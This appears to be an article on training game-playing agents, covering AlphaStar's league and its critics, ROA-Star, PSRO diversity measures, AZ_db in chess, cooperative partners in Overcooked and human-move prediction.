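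One Grandmaster said the agent could play different strategies from match to match. But the team had given it a human z in half of its games, so some of that variety came from which z was drawn, not from the agent's own choice of plan. In a separate test without z, the agent responded differently to different opponents, building many Hydralisks against Mutalisks and more Overseers against Lurkers. But it already had hand-written rules to prepare for Hydralisks when it saw enemy air units and to make Overseers when it saw Lurkers. These responses therefore show that the rules worked, and are weaker evidence that varied opponents taught the agent to adapt.

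### Exploiters that stopped finding weaknesses

AlphaStar's own exploiters also did worse as training went on. Vinyals and colleagues took the main exploiters' decline as a sign that the main agents had become harder to beat. They noted that the main agents improved against the 17 validation agents, which they had not met in training.

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2023) offer another explanation in *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*. They rebuilt AlphaStar's league for Protoss mirror matches on one map and saw the same decline. They suspected that the exploiters had become worse at finding weaknesses, because a random search through all possible strategies rarely finds one that beats a strong agent. If so, the main agent could have serious weaknesses that no opponent in its league would reveal.

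To test this, they built a league called ROA-Star that gave most exploiters a particular plan to pursue. They took the plans from 193 human build orders, which they had chosen from different clusters to cover a wide range of strategies. At each reset, an exploiter received one of three roles:

- With a 50% chance, it started from the supervised policy and received a plan that the main agent followed badly. These exploiters looked for strategies that the main agent had neglected.
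- With a 30% chance, it started from the current main agent and received one of the plans with which the main agent won most often. These exploiters refined the details of a strong strategy.
- With a 20% chance, it trained without a plan, as in AlphaStar.

An exploiter kept its plan until the next reset, whereas a main agent drew a new one for each game.

AlphaStar's edit-distance reward did not work well for the neglected plans, because agents could earn much of it by building the common items in a build order and leaving out the few that made the plan work. Huang and colleagues instead rewarded the agent for each correct item up to its first mistake, and added a training term that made the missed item more probable. In tests on six difficult build orders, agents that had completed all the earlier items built the last one correctly in 50% to 80% of cases, while agents trained with AlphaStar's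 reward never did.

### Predicting what the opponent is doing

Huang and colleagues also noticed that AlphaStar rarely scouted in its published ladder games. They trained a separate network on human games to predict what the fog of war hid, including the opponent's unit counts by type, current research and the locations of its important buildings. Their agent received this network's summary of the opponent as an extra input.

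The agent also earned a reward for scouting. Every 30 seconds, the program compared the prediction error with its lowest value in the following 30 seconds. If the error fell from 5.0 to 4.2, for example, the reward was 0.8. If the error only rose, the reward was zero, because predictions become harder as a game goes on.

The table shows each version's result against its most difficult opponent among the main agents after five days of training:

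| League | Worst win rate |
|---|---|
| Copy of AlphaStar | 6% |
| With exploiters given random human plans | 12% |
| With opponent prediction and scouting reward | 19% |
| With exploiters given selected plans | 21% |
| ROA-Star, with both changes | 50% |

Opponent prediction raised the agent's win rate from 22% to 52% against an opponent that specialized in Stalkers able to teleport short distances, and by 6 to 10 points against three other specialists. The versions with and without opponent prediction still preferred the same sequence of technology buildings, but the version with it departed from that sequence more readily when the opponent's strategy called for something else.

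After ten days, Huang and colleagues played the main agents against every player from both leagues. The AlphaStar copy won 70% of its games on average but only 1% against its toughest opponent. ROA-Star's main agent won 84% on average and 44% against its toughest opponent. The 1% result supports their explanation of the declining exploiters, at least in the copy, because its league had left a severe weakness uncorrected. The copy trained for only about a twentieth as many steps as AlphaStar, so the original may have been less vulnerable.

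They also compared how varied the exploiters were by recording what each one built in 100 games against the same opponent. They combined the similarities between these builds into a score that is near zero when many exploiters build almost the same things. The score was 0.002 for the AlphaStar copy and 0.229 for ROA-Star.

### Repeated matches against professionals

ROA-Star trained for 50 days and then played 20 games against each of three leading Protoss professionals. The players could watch replays between games, and the researchers encouraged them to try different strategies to find a weakness. A second session followed a week later. The agent played without a prescribed z.

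ROA-Star drew 10–10 with the players Jieshi and MacSed and beat Cyan 12–8. Huang and colleagues take this as evidence that the players didn't find a strategy that reliably beats the agent. The order of the games makes this conclusion less certain, because ROA-Star won at least three of the first five games against each player, so Jieshi and MacSed must each have won at least eight of the last 15. With so few games, this could be chance, but it would also be expected if the players were learning the agent's habits. ROA-Star also played two best-of-three matches against herO, then the world's second-ranked Protoss player, winning the first 2–0 and losing the second 2–1.

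These matches are a more demanding test than AlphaStar's anonymous ladder games, in which opponents could not study the agent, but they cover only one race and one map.

### Leagues in other games

Two StarCraft II projects from 2025 used language models instead of a league. *SC2Arena and StarEvolve* rates language-model agents by playing them against each other, and *Society of Mind Meets Real-Time Strategy* trains small language models to imitate human games.

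Researchers have used parts of the league in smaller games. *FootsiesGym* (2026), a benchmark based on a fighting game, uses prioritized past opponents in 20% of games and self-play in the rest. It sets p to ½, which would give the three opponents in the matchmaking example 16%, 37% and 47% of the games. In *Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games* (2026), the pool holds one strong fixed agent and at most eight past copies of the learner. When a ninth copy is added, the program normally removes the one that the learner beats most often.

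Past copies of one agent tend to share its habits, so *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes 25% of its opponents from a fixed pool of 20 separately trained policies. Four of these were trained only for fast laps, without regard to other racers, and drive aggressively and take high risks.

Simpler games may not need a league. Straka and colleagues trained their Generals.io agent only against its own current version, but they stress that the game is much lighter than StarCraft II and that one graphics processor is enough to train an agent for it.

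A league also doesn't guarantee that an agent is hard to exploit. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a test in which researchers froze an agent and trained a new opponent solely to beat it. League training made agents more robust than their starting policy, but the new opponent eventually won about 94% of its games against the league-trained agent, so that agent was far from an equilibrium strategy.

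## What opponents and analysts saw in AlphaStar's play

Professionals who played AlphaStar praised the variety and originality of its play, but analysts who later reviewed its games called it predictable. They disagreed partly because they were judging different programs under different conditions.

| | Matches of December 2018 | Live game, January 2019 | Final ladder version, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
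| Agents | A different one in each game | One new agent | One network per race |
| AlphaStar's race | Protoss | Protoss | All three |
| View | Whole map at once, except under the fog of war | Through a movable camera | Through a movable camera |
| Opponents knew it was a program | Yes | Yes | No |
| Result | 10 wins | 1 loss | 61 wins, 29 losses |

### Ten games against ten agents

AlphaStar beat MaNa's teammate Dario "TLO" Wünsch 5–0 a week before it beat MaNa by the same score. TLO normally plays Zerg but had to play Protoss, the only race DeepMind had trained AlphaStar to play. He said that AlphaStar "takes well-known strategies and turns them on their head" and had shown him strategies he hadn't thought of.

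DeepMind drew the agents for these matches from the league's equilibrium mixture without replacement, so no agent played twice. *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (Korzekwa, 2019) counts 11 agents in 11 games, including the live game. The agents also had different training goals, such as building more of a particular unit. The variety that TLO and MaNa noticed therefore came from differences among the agents. A player who had worked out one agent's habits faced a different agent in the next game.

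The agents did have some habits in common. Korzekwa notes that AlphaStar tended to combine Stalkers, which shoot from the ground, with a type of flying unit. He also thinks it probably won through speed, whereas DeepMind had credited its decisions, partly because it averaged only 277 actions per minute against MaNa's 390. But many of MaNa's actions did nothing, such as switching rapidly between groups of units without giving them orders.

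Korzekwa therefore looked at short bursts of fighting. In 15 games between professionals, players typically peaked at 200 to 350 actions per minute over five seconds of combat, and he could not confirm that anyone exceeded 450. AlphaStar averaged more than 500 six times in its games against MaNa, without an inaccurate click. Korzekwa is not an expert player and judged by eye what counted as combat, but the gap is large. If speed decided the matches, the 10–0 score is weak evidence that AlphaStar's plans were good.

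### How MaNa won the live game

On 24 January 2019, DeepMind announced the results in a live broadcast, and MaNa played one more game. His opponent was a new agent that had to move a camera around the map and had trained for seven days, half as long as the agents that had beaten him.

MaNa harassed AlphaStar's base and drew its army to the wrong places. Liu compares this to a later ladder game in which an opponent used a flying transport to keep AlphaStar's Zerg army occupied for a long time. MaNa also kept an Observer, an invisible unit that cannot attack, in the agent's base. He could see nearly everything the agent built, and it never responded.

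Korzekwa considers three explanations. The camera may have been too hard to handle, the training may have been too short, or the agents may always have had this weakness, which MaNa had only just found. He favours the first two. The agents that played TLO had also trained for about a week, and they lost 94% of their games against the agents that later beat MaNa.

DeepMind rated the camera agent almost level with an agent that saw the whole map, which counts against the first explanation. But those ratings came from games against the league, so they could not reveal a weakness that no agent in the league had learned to exploit. They therefore don't show whether the earlier agents had the same weakness.

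### Professionals on the ladder version

For the 2019 ladder games, DeepMind restricted AlphaStar to a camera view and 22 actions in five seconds. TLO, who helped set these limits, found the result fair and said that AlphaStar's control "doesn't feel superhuman". MaNa was excited to see it develop strategies different from human players', although he could "still spot some of the system's weaknesses". Kelazhur called its gameplay "unimaginably unusual".

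These comments come from DeepMind's announcement, and TLO was a member of the AlphaStar team. They describe how original the play was, which is different from how varied it was, since a player who used the same strange opening in every game could receive all three comments.

AlphaStar was difficult to keep anonymous. It never used control groups, the keyboard shortcuts skilled players use to select their units, and people who watched recordings of their games learned to recognise it. Vinyals and colleagues stopped testing a mid-training version while its rating was still rising, because it had lost its anonymity after 50 games.

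### The same openings again and again

Liu watched the 90 published games of the final version, 30 for each race, and recorded the opening, the scouting and the course of each. Counting from his tables gives:

| | Protoss | Terran | Zerg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games won | 25 of 30 | 18 of 30 | 18 of 30 |
| Won against Grandmasters | 11 of 14 | 5 of 15 | 7 of 13 |
| Usual opening | Adepts, then Oracles | Second base, then Hellions | Second base, then Ravagers |
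| Games with that opening | 27 of 27 recorded | 21 of 30 | 28 of 30 |
| Games with scouting | 15 | 5, near its own base | None by a worker |
| Effective actions per minute, AlphaStar and opponent | 182 and 154 | 176 and 179 | 202 and 166 |

AlphaStar used fast units (Adepts, Oracles and Hellions) to raid the opponent's workers, while Ravagers usually led an early attack. The Protoss agent built a second base first in every recorded game against Zerg and in three of four against Terran, but never against Protoss. Given the opponent's race, Liu's labels for the Protoss agent's openings have an entropy of only about 0.1 bits. The Zerg openings have about 0.35 bits and the Terran openings, with nine different labels, about 2.5 bits. Some of the Terran labels probably differ only because a game ended before the next type of unit appeared.

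The most direct evidence that the final agents played few strategies on the ladder comes from one analyst's rough labels and covers only openings. Liu's notes on the Protoss games also mention Disruptors, Immortals, Phoenixes and Dark Templars, so the later armies were more varied than the openings.

The blog post *AlphaStar impressive for RL progress not for AGI progress*, written days after the 2019 paper, reaches a similar verdict. It credits each race with a few solid builds and excellent unit control but finds little creativity. It also argues that because the Zerg agents always attacked early, the Terran and Protoss agents never practised against a Zerg player who builds up for a long game, and so did worse against human Zergs.

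Liu's tables don't support that last claim for the final version. Its Terran and Protoss agents won 20 of 27 games against Zerg players and 23 of 33 against other players. The post drew partly on summer games played by an earlier version, which may have had the weakness.

### Scouting and cannon rushes

The critics' other main complaint is that AlphaStar paid little attention to its opponent. Huang and colleagues noticed the lack of scouting in the same published games, and also write that Grandmasters easily beat AlphaStar with uncommon strategies. Their reading supports Liu's, but they examined no new games and were presenting a competing program.

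One commenter on the blog post first wrote that AlphaStar looked at enemy units but not at enemy buildings, which reveal what the opponent is planning. He changed his claim to "It scouts, but not well" after watching an interview with TLO and project leader Oriol Vinyals. They had shown AlphaStar checking for a particular Zerg building early in a game, but said that it scouted worse than it did other things and that this hurt its strategies.

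AlphaStar's clearest failures came against the cannon rush. The attacker secretly builds a Pylon, which powers other Protoss buildings, near the defender's base, then adds armed towers called Photon Cannons closer and closer to it. The defender has to destroy the cannons before they are finished. In one of AlphaStar's losses as Protoss, the attacker put a cannon in a narrow space behind two Pylons. AlphaStar split its workers between the Pylons and the cannon, and the cannon survived.

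Liu attributes four of AlphaStar's losses to cannon rushes, two as Protoss and two as Zerg. His notes mention enemy cannons near its bases in nine games, and AlphaStar lost seven of them. It won 59 of the other 81 games.

AlphaStar had met cannon rushes in training. Human players use them, and quick ones were popular early in the 2018 league before its agents abandoned them. But the league's matchmaking gave main agents little practice against opponents they nearly always beat, so these agents may have learned to stop the usual cannon rush and then seen too few clever variations.

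Other losses involved information that AlphaStar already had. In one game, its scout saw that a Zerg opponent had not built a second base, a common sign of an early attack. AlphaStar carried on as usual and lost to that attack. In another, its army walked back and forth for minutes under fire from Lurkers, which attack while invisible. Liu asks whether AlphaStar knew that invisible units call for a detector. Liu also notes that it had an Observer, which can detect them, and did not replace it after losing it. This suggests that AlphaStar responded poorly, but not necessarily that it was completely unaware of the rule.

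### How much do these criticisms prove?

Any StarCraft player has to choose an opening before seeing much of the opponent's, and a worker sent to scout stops gathering resources. Liu accepts that AlphaStar may have learned to keep its workers at home because this worked better on average. But AlphaStar also ignored a warning it had already seen, and that mistake was not due to hidden information. ROA-Star improved by predicting its opponent, which suggests that AlphaStar could have played better by attending more closely to its own.

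Repeating an opening is also less of a weakness on the ladder than in a tournament. An anonymous player who meets each opponent only once loses little by being predictable, and human ladder players often repeat their favourite builds for the same reason. Liu contrasts AlphaStar with the professional Classic, who used six different tactics in six games of a 2019 final. But Classic was playing the same well-prepared opponent every time, so the comparison would be fairer if AlphaStar had faced someone who could study it.

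After the ladder test, a newer version of AlphaStar beat Joona "Serral" Sotala, the 2018 world champion, 4–1 in a series of show matches. The blog post's author withdrew his suggestion that DeepMind had given up on beating the best players. He kept his criticism of AlphaStar's strategy, because in the game it lost, it kept building units suited to stopping an early Zerg attack while Serral's late-game army destroyed them. Another commenter pointed to a streamer who won seven of ten games against AlphaStar at the same event, and thought the streamer had largely figured out how it played by the end. Ten games by one player prove little, but this is what one would expect if AlphaStar's predictability mattered mainly to opponents who met it repeatedly.

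The critics also disagree about the cause. The post cites a lack of causal reasoning ("if I did X then they could do Y"), while Liu cites the absence of a search procedure like AlphaGo's. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied to the post that causal reasoning is just another kind of computation that training could find. He pointed out that the network from DeepMind's later Go programs plays at a professional level even without search. He thought AlphaStar may have needed a larger network and more training rather than a different method.

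### Complaints about control

The criticisms of openings, scouting and cannon rushes concern narrow strategy. Liu's complaints about speed, precision and the camera are about whether AlphaStar competed fairly. That is a separate issue, since a program with perfect aim could still play many different strategies.

On the ladder, Protoss AlphaStar averaged fewer actions per minute than its opponents, 200 against 247, but more "effective" actions, a count that excludes useless repeated clicks. It also spent a smaller share of its actions on moving the camera. Liu estimates that, excluding camera movements, it made 58% more effective actions per minute than its opponents. It never misclicked, lost no time moving a mouse, and could select its own units outside the camera's view. In one game it used workers to defend its base against a group of Zerglings, kept pulling injured workers out of the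 fight, and killed every Zergling while losing two workers.

Control and strategy may still be connected. Liu argues that AlphaStar could make risky raids and stick to a fixed plan because it won many fights through precise control. Vinyals and colleagues offered a similar explanation for why agents with a looser action limit were weaker. But speed alone does not explain the ladder results. The Zerg agent had the largest lead in effective actions, yet it beat Grandmasters less often than the Protoss agent did.

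## Training for several strong ways of playing

AlphaStar's league gave its agents varied opponents, but the agent DeepMind put on the ladder still used few openings. Other researchers train directly for variety by rewarding a new agent for differing from existing ones, training one network to play in several styles, or changing a game's rewards so that different strategies win.

### One best response at a time

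Several of these methods build on policy-space response oracles (PSRO), a training loop from *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017). It treats each trained agent as a single move in a larger game:

1. Start with one agent that plays at random.
2. Play all the agents in the population against each other and record their average scores in a table.
3. Compute the Nash equilibrium of the table, which is a mixture of the existing agents.
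4. Train a new agent by reinforcement learning to beat that mixture, add it to the population and return to step 2.

In the weighted rock-paper-scissors game, a population that starts with rock adds paper, then scissors. The equilibrium of its table is then the correct mixture of 25% rock, 50% paper and 25% scissors. Before each game against an opponent, the program draws one agent from the final mixture.

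The loop takes a lot of computation because every round trains a whole agent. The table also grows with the square of the population. With 50 agents it has 1,225 pairings, and each needs enough games for a reliable average.

PSRO rewards a new agent only for beating the current mixture, not for being different. Since reinforcement learning finds only approximate best responses, the new agent may be a near copy of an old one. Perez Nieves, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Modelling Behavioural Diversity for Learning in Open-Ended Games*, blame this repetition for PSRO's tendency to stop improving and add a diversity term to prevent it.

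### Measuring diversity by results

An earlier attempt, rectified Nash, comes from *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019). It measures the "effective diversity" of a population as

d = Σ_i Σ_j p_i p_j · max(φ(i, j), 0)

where p_i is agent *i*'s share of the equilibrium mixture and φ(i, j) is its average score against agent *j*. If one agent beats all the others, d is zero. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, it is one third. To increase d, each agent in the mixture trains only against opponents that it already beats or ties with, so it improves its strengths and ignores its weaknesses. AlphaStar's matchmaking did the opposite and gave agents extra games against their hardest opponents.

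Ignoring weaknesses can end training too early. Perez Nieves and colleagues describe a version of rock-paper-scissors with a fourth move that earns 0.4 points against each of the other three, which makes it the best move in the game. Once the population contains rock, paper and scissors, the rock agent trains only against rock and scissors. Against those two, rock earns an average of 0.5 and the fourth move only 0.4, so the agent keeps playing rock. The paper and scissors agents also keep their moves for the same reason. Plain PSRO would train against all three and find the fourth move immediately.

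Perez Nieves and colleagues instead compare the agents' whole rows in the table of results. If M is the table, with one row per agent and one column per opponent, their score is

Diversity = Tr(I − (MMᵀ + I)⁻¹)

where I is the identity matrix and Tr adds up the diagonal. The formula gives the average size of a randomly drawn group of agents. The probability of drawing a group is proportional to the determinant of its part of MMᵀ, which is the squared volume that the agents' rows span. Two agents with identical results span no volume, so they never appear in the same group.

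Suppose agent A always beats opponent X and breaks even against Y and Z, while agent B always beats Y and breaks even against X and Z. A win counts +1 and a loss −1. The table shows what a third agent adds:

| Third agent | Against X | Against Y | Against Z | Diversity of the population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | | 1.00 |
| Exact copy of A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.17 |
| Near copy of A | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 | 1.15 |
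| Specialist against Z | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.50 |
| Agent that always resigns | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1.50 |

The near copy adds no new kind of agent, and it raises the score slightly only because the random group now has two chances to include an agent like A. A simpler measure, the rank of the table, would rise as much from adding the near copy as from adding the specialist.

The last row shows a weakness of the measure. An agent that resigns every game adds as much diversity as one that always beats Z, because multiplying M by its own transpose removes the difference between winning and losing. In training, the diversity score is only a bonus:

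average score against the opponents' mixture + τ · Diversity

When the weight τ is small, an agent loses more than it gains by resigning. But if τ is above about 2.9, an agent that resigns gets a higher total than a near copy of A that breaks even against the mixture.

Perez Nieves and colleagues tested the method on tables of results from 28 games, including one for 888 agents from AlphaStar's training. With fewer than 50 agents in its population, the method reached lower exploitability than the versions of PSRO they compared it with. They used the table to mix existing StarCraft agents and did not train new ones. The experiments therefore show that the bonus helps to choose a good set of agents from many, but not whether it helps reinforcement learning to discover new strategies in a large game.

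### Different but not stronger

In *Policy Space Diversity for Non-Transitive Games*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023) argue that methods like these promote the wrong kind of diversity. The methods' developers had justified them by proving that each new agent enlarges the "gamescape", the set of results that mixtures of the agents can achieve against the current opponents. Yao and colleagues prove that a larger gamescape is neither sufficient nor necessary for a stronger population. They consider a population stronger when it has lower population exploitability, which is the most any opponent could gain against the population's safest mixture.

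In the example above, the resigning agent enlarges the gamescape because no mixture of A and B loses to everyone, but it gives the population no better way to play. Conversely, a new agent could have the same results as A against X, Y and Z but do better than A against an opponent the population has never met. Adding this agent would leave the gamescape unchanged but could lower exploitability.

*Unifying Behavioral and Response Diversity for Open-ended Learning in Zero-sum Games*, a 2021 paper on combining diversity measures, calls differences in results "response diversity" and differences in the situations and actions an agent produces "behavioural diversity". Yao and colleagues chose a measure of the agents' actions. Their new agent maximizes

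average score against the opponents' mixture + λ · (smallest average KL divergence from any mixture of the existing agents)

A new agent earns no bonus for behaviour that a mixture of the old agents can already produce. Enlarging the set of available mixtures can never raise population exploitability, so this bonus is safer than one for a larger gamescape. But the resigning agent also enlarges the set without making the population stronger. The KL divergence also still treats interchangeable orders as different.

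In tests, the new method did better than its predecessors. Goofspiel is a card game of simultaneous bids in which every fixed strategy loses to a simple counter. In the version with eight point cards, Yao and colleagues' agents won 58% of their games against plain PSRO, 63% against a version that trains several agents in parallel, and 64% against rectified Nash. Rectified Nash won only 39% of its games against plain PSRO, so its diversity term made its agents weaker.

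More recent evidence suggests a modest role for diversity. *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2026) reports that, in the largest games tested and at the same training budget, its method achieved lower population exploitability than Yao and colleagues' method. It concludes that favouring diverse agents does not reliably improve a population. Adding a diversity bonus to its method did help overall, most clearly in Leduc poker, a simplified game with six cards, but the gains in the other games were smaller or inconsistent.

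### One network, several styles

A population of separate networks takes a lot of training and storage. Researchers can instead train one network with an extra input, often called a latent code, that sets its style of play. AlphaStar's statistic z is one such input.

*Learning a Behavioral Repertoire from Demonstrations* applies the idea to 7,777 human StarCraft II games between Terran and Zerg. The researchers described each Terran player's style by the proportions of 15 types of army units, then compressed these proportions into two numbers. A network learned to predict the player's next build-order choice from the game state and these two numbers. A simple script carried out the choices and controlled the fighting.

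They then requested four styles by setting the two numbers. For comparison, they trained a separate network on the games of each style. Each version played 100 games against the game's built-in "easy" Zerg opponent:

| Requested style | Wins, separate network for each style | Wins, one network with the style as input |
|---|---|---|
| Early attack with Hellions and Cyclones | 3 | 27 |
| Marines only | 7 | 76 |
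| Many Marines with Siege Tanks | 18 | 47 |
| Fewer Marines, more Widow Mines | 0 | 16 |

Ordinary imitation without a style input won 41 games. The separate networks were probably weak because each learned from fewer than 200 games, while the shared network learned general skills from all the games. The shared network followed the requested style less closely in most cases, but it could play all four styles without further training.

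The researchers also let a program choose the style before each game. After trying each style once, it picked the one with the highest value of

(average wins so far) + C · √(2 ln t / n)

where *t* is the number of games played, *n* is the number played with that style and C sets how much to explore. It won 61 of 100 games and used the Marines-only style in 59 of them. The network still had all its styles, but choosing among them by win rate brought back the concentration on one plan. The opponent was also weak and never adapted, so these games gave no reason to vary.

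### A team of chess players

AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero, learned chess from self-play and normally settles on one way of playing. *Diversifying AI* (Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues, 2023) extended it into AZ_db, a team of ten players that share one network. A code sets which player the network plays as.

Player 0 trains only to win. For the other nine, the reward combines the game's result r_e with a diversity reward r_d:

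r = λ r_e + (1 − λ) r_d

To compute r_d, the program keeps a list of numbers ψ for each player that records how often each kind of piece stands on each square in that player's games, along with its castling rights. For player *i*, it finds the teammate *j* with the most similar list. If D is the distance between the two lists and φ describes the position after a move, the diversity reward is

r_d = (1 − (D / ℓ₀)³) · φ · (ψ_i − ψ_j)

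The last part is positive when the position has features that player *i* reaches more often than its teammate. The first part controls how different the players become. It is 0.875 when D is half the target distance ℓ₀, so the player gains by becoming more distinctive. At the target it is zero, and the player can concentrate on winning. At one and a half times the target it is about −2.4, which pulls the players back together. Zahavy and colleagues note that without such a limit, adding a diversity reward often produces players that are either strong or different, but not both.

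The players developed different habits. One favoured placing a bishop on the long diagonal beside its king, and another castled late. Across 3,233 known opening positions, the ten players chose an average of 2.45 different moves per position with 400 steps of search per move, as in training, but only 1.65 with 100,000 steps. Zahavy and colleagues suggest that strong play may leave less room for variety, as the spinning-top theory predicts, or that the variety produced by the diversity reward may be specific to the amount of search used in training.

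The extra variety reduced strength only slightly. Zahavy and colleagues played each of the ten players against a newly trained AlphaZero that had played the same total number of training games. The matches started from 74 openings chosen to favour one side, and each program played both colours. All ten players were stronger than AlphaZero, by 21 to 30 Elo points. Player 0 was the strongest, but only by about eight points over the weakest player trained for diversity. The improvement over AlphaZero may come from the more varied games that the shared network learned from.

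Choosing the best player for each opening raised the advantage to 50 points; perfect hindsight would have raised it to 60. The researchers chose using each player's results from the same opening in 499 other games against the same AlphaZero, though about 90 games were enough in a separate test. The players do have specialities, but exploiting them this way takes a long record against a known opponent.

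### Solving puzzles as a team

Zahavy and colleagues also tested the team on chess puzzles, including many that people had collected because they confuse computers. Each player searched the position separately, and a rule picked one player's answer without knowing the solution. The rule considered only the players whose estimates of the position were close to the highest, and chose the one with the lowest estimate to avoid trusting an overconfident player.

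| Puzzle set (number of puzzles) | AlphaZero | Player 0 | Team, answer chosen by the rule | At least one player correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenge (15) | 30% | 42% | 42% | 53% |
| Penrose (53) | 45% | 50% | 50% | 55% |
| Hard Talkchess (200) | 66% | 68% | 78% | 84% |
| Lichess (560) | 94% | 96% | 98% | 99% |
| Strategic Test Suite (1,088) | 97% | 97% | 97% | 99% |

The clearest gain from the rule is on Hard Talkchess. The Challenge set is so small that the 12-point difference between AlphaZero and player 0 amounts to about two puzzles. The results also come from one training run. The last column shows that when the rule picked a wrong answer, at least one player had often found the right one.

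The team searched ten times as much as a single player, so part of its advantage could come from the extra attempts. The researchers tested this in a smaller experiment on the Lichess puzzles by giving player 0 several attempts with different random seeds. Teams of different players solved more puzzles than player 0 did with the same number of attempts, which is good evidence that the differences between players helped. Separately trained copies of ordinary AlphaZero also solved more puzzles together than one copy did, but each copy needed its own training run. Stockfish 15, a leading chess program, solved more puzzles on all five sets than the team did using its selection rule.

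A separate experiment by Zahavy and colleagues helps to explain the gain. They let a smaller AlphaZero start some of its training games from the puzzle positions, without giving it the solutions, and its score on the Penrose set rose from 4% to 96%. AlphaZero could evaluate these positions once it had practised them, but self-play from the normal starting position rarely reached anything similar. Players with different habits reach different positions in training, so at least one of them is more likely to have practised positions like those in a given puzzle.

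The researchers also tried six ways of matching the players against each other, including PSRO and rectified Nash, but none had a clear advantage over simple self-play. They suggest this is because chess is largely transitive, so an agent has less need for opponents that beat each other in a cycle.

### Changing the rewards

An agent sometimes misses a good strategy because the strategy works only when others use it too. In *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization*, Tang, Yu and colleagues (2021) address this by training agents under randomly changed rewards.

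In a made-up example, two hunters each choose between a stag and a hare. A hare is worth 3 points whatever the partner does. A stag is worth 4 points to each hunter if both go after it, but a hunter who tries alone loses 10. If the partner chooses the stag with probability *p*, the stag is worth 14*p* − 10 points on average, which is more than the hare only if *p* is above about 93%. Two agents that start by choosing at random will both learn to hunt hares. If a changed version gives 3 points for hunting a stag alone, the stag is worth 3 + *p* on average, and both agents learn to hunt it. When the original rewards return, each agent's partner is already hunting the stag, so neither gains by switching to hares.

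Tang and colleagues used this approach to find several distinct strategies in small grid games and in Agar.io, an online game in which players control cells that grow by eating smaller ones. Ordinary training, even with advanced exploration methods, always produced a single strategy that gave every player less reward than they could have earned. The researchers then trained the best of the discovered strategies further, and used the whole set as opponents to train an agent that adapts. The approach requires a training run for each changed version of the game, and many of these runs may yield nothing useful.

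### Keeping the best of each kind

In quality-diversity search, the designer decides in advance which differences matter. A common version, MAP-Elites, divides the possible behaviours into cells and keeps the best solution found for each cell. It repeatedly makes a random change to a stored solution, tests the result, and stores it in the cell that matches its behaviour if it scores higher than the solution already there.

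If a designer sorted StarCraft strategies into cells by their share of flying units, an air assault that wins 48% of its games would stay in the collection alongside an early attack that wins 52%, because the two would not compete for the same cell. This removes the pressure that eliminated the air assault in ordinary training. However, a cell can hold a bad strategy if the search has found nothing better of that kind.

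*Learning a Behavioral Repertoire from Demonstrations* points out that such searches often produce hundreds or thousands of separate networks. In robotics, each cell can hold a different way of walking, and a damaged robot can try them until it finds one that still works. The method gives useful variety only if the designer picks useful categories, and the same is true of the contents of AlphaStar's z.

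### Partners for people

In cooperative games, an agent needs to train with varied partners so that it can work with unfamiliar people. The usual test is based on Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen and prepare and deliver dishes together. Two agents that train only with each other may learn that one always passes the counter on the left and the other on the right. A human who doesn't follow this convention then keeps blocking the agent's way.

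*Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, 2021) describes a method called fictitious co-play. The method first trains several agents separately by self-play and saves copies of each at different stages of training. It then trains a final agent to cooperate as well as possible with all the saved copies. The separate runs produce partners with different habits without a diversity bonus, and the early copies provide partners that are still clumsy.

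In the cooking game, the final agent scored significantly higher with unfamiliar programs and people than agents trained by self-play or in an ordinary population. It also did better than an agent trained with a model of human players, and people strongly preferred it as a partner. Training with partners that do not imitate people can therefore prepare an agent to work with people, at least in a small kitchen with few sensible habits.

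*Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2021) adds a diversity bonus to the first stage. For an action *a* in situation *s*, each partner receives the extra reward

−α log p̄(a|s)

where p̄(a|s) is the average probability that the partners in the population give to that action, and α is the weight of the bonus. Partners therefore gain by doing what the others rarely do. If one cook always goes left and another always goes right, each has zero entropy, but their average policy has one bit.

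Two identical cooks who each pick a side at random also have an average entropy of one bit, so they earn the same bonus as two cooks with different habits. The cooperation method therefore needs a test with partners from outside the population. The agent was tested first with a network trained to imitate human players, and then with people who played with it through a website.

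## Predicting human moves in chess and Go

A group of agents may have many different styles and still play nothing like a person. Researchers usually judge how humanlike an agent's play is by its move-matching accuracy, or how often it picks the move a human played. They do this mostly in chess and Go, where huge numbers of games have been recorded and each move is a single, clear choice.

### Different play, same score

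Move-matching accuracy depends only on which move a model ranks first. Suppose 40% of the many people who reached a position chose move A, 35% chose B and 25% chose C. The table compares three models of these players. Cross-entropy is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the move the person made, so lower is better.

| Model's probabilities for A, B, C | Accuracy of its most probable move | Accuracy if it draws its move at random | Cross-entropy |
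|---|---|---|---|
| 40%, 35%, 25% | 40% | 34.5% | 1.08 nats |
| 98%, 1%, 1% | 40% | 39.8% | 2.77 nats |
| 1%, 98%, 1% | 35% | 35.0% | 3.00 nats |

The top model's choices match the players' proportions exactly, and the model below it nearly always picks A, but both have an accuracy of 40%. Cross-entropy distinguishes them. Its lowest possible value here is 1.08 nats (units based on the natural logarithm), the entropy of the players' choices. The model that nearly always picks B plays differently from the one that nearly always picks A, but its accuracy is only five percentage points lower.

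Suppose human players in some position choose move A 40% of the time and two other moves 35% and 25% of the time. An agent that plays like them, by drawing its moves in the same proportions, matches their moves only 34.5% of the time (0.40² + 0.35² + 0.25²). If reinforcement learning narrowed the agent until it always played A, it would match them 40% of the time.

### Maia and the engines

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, adapted AlphaZero's network design to predict human moves instead of winning ones. They sorted games from the chess site Lichess into bands of 100 rating points, from 1100 to 1900, and trained a separate network on 12 million games from each band. They tested these nine networks, called Maia, on 10,000 other games per band, leaving out each player's first five moves, which many people play from memory, and any move made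 with less than 30 seconds on the clock.

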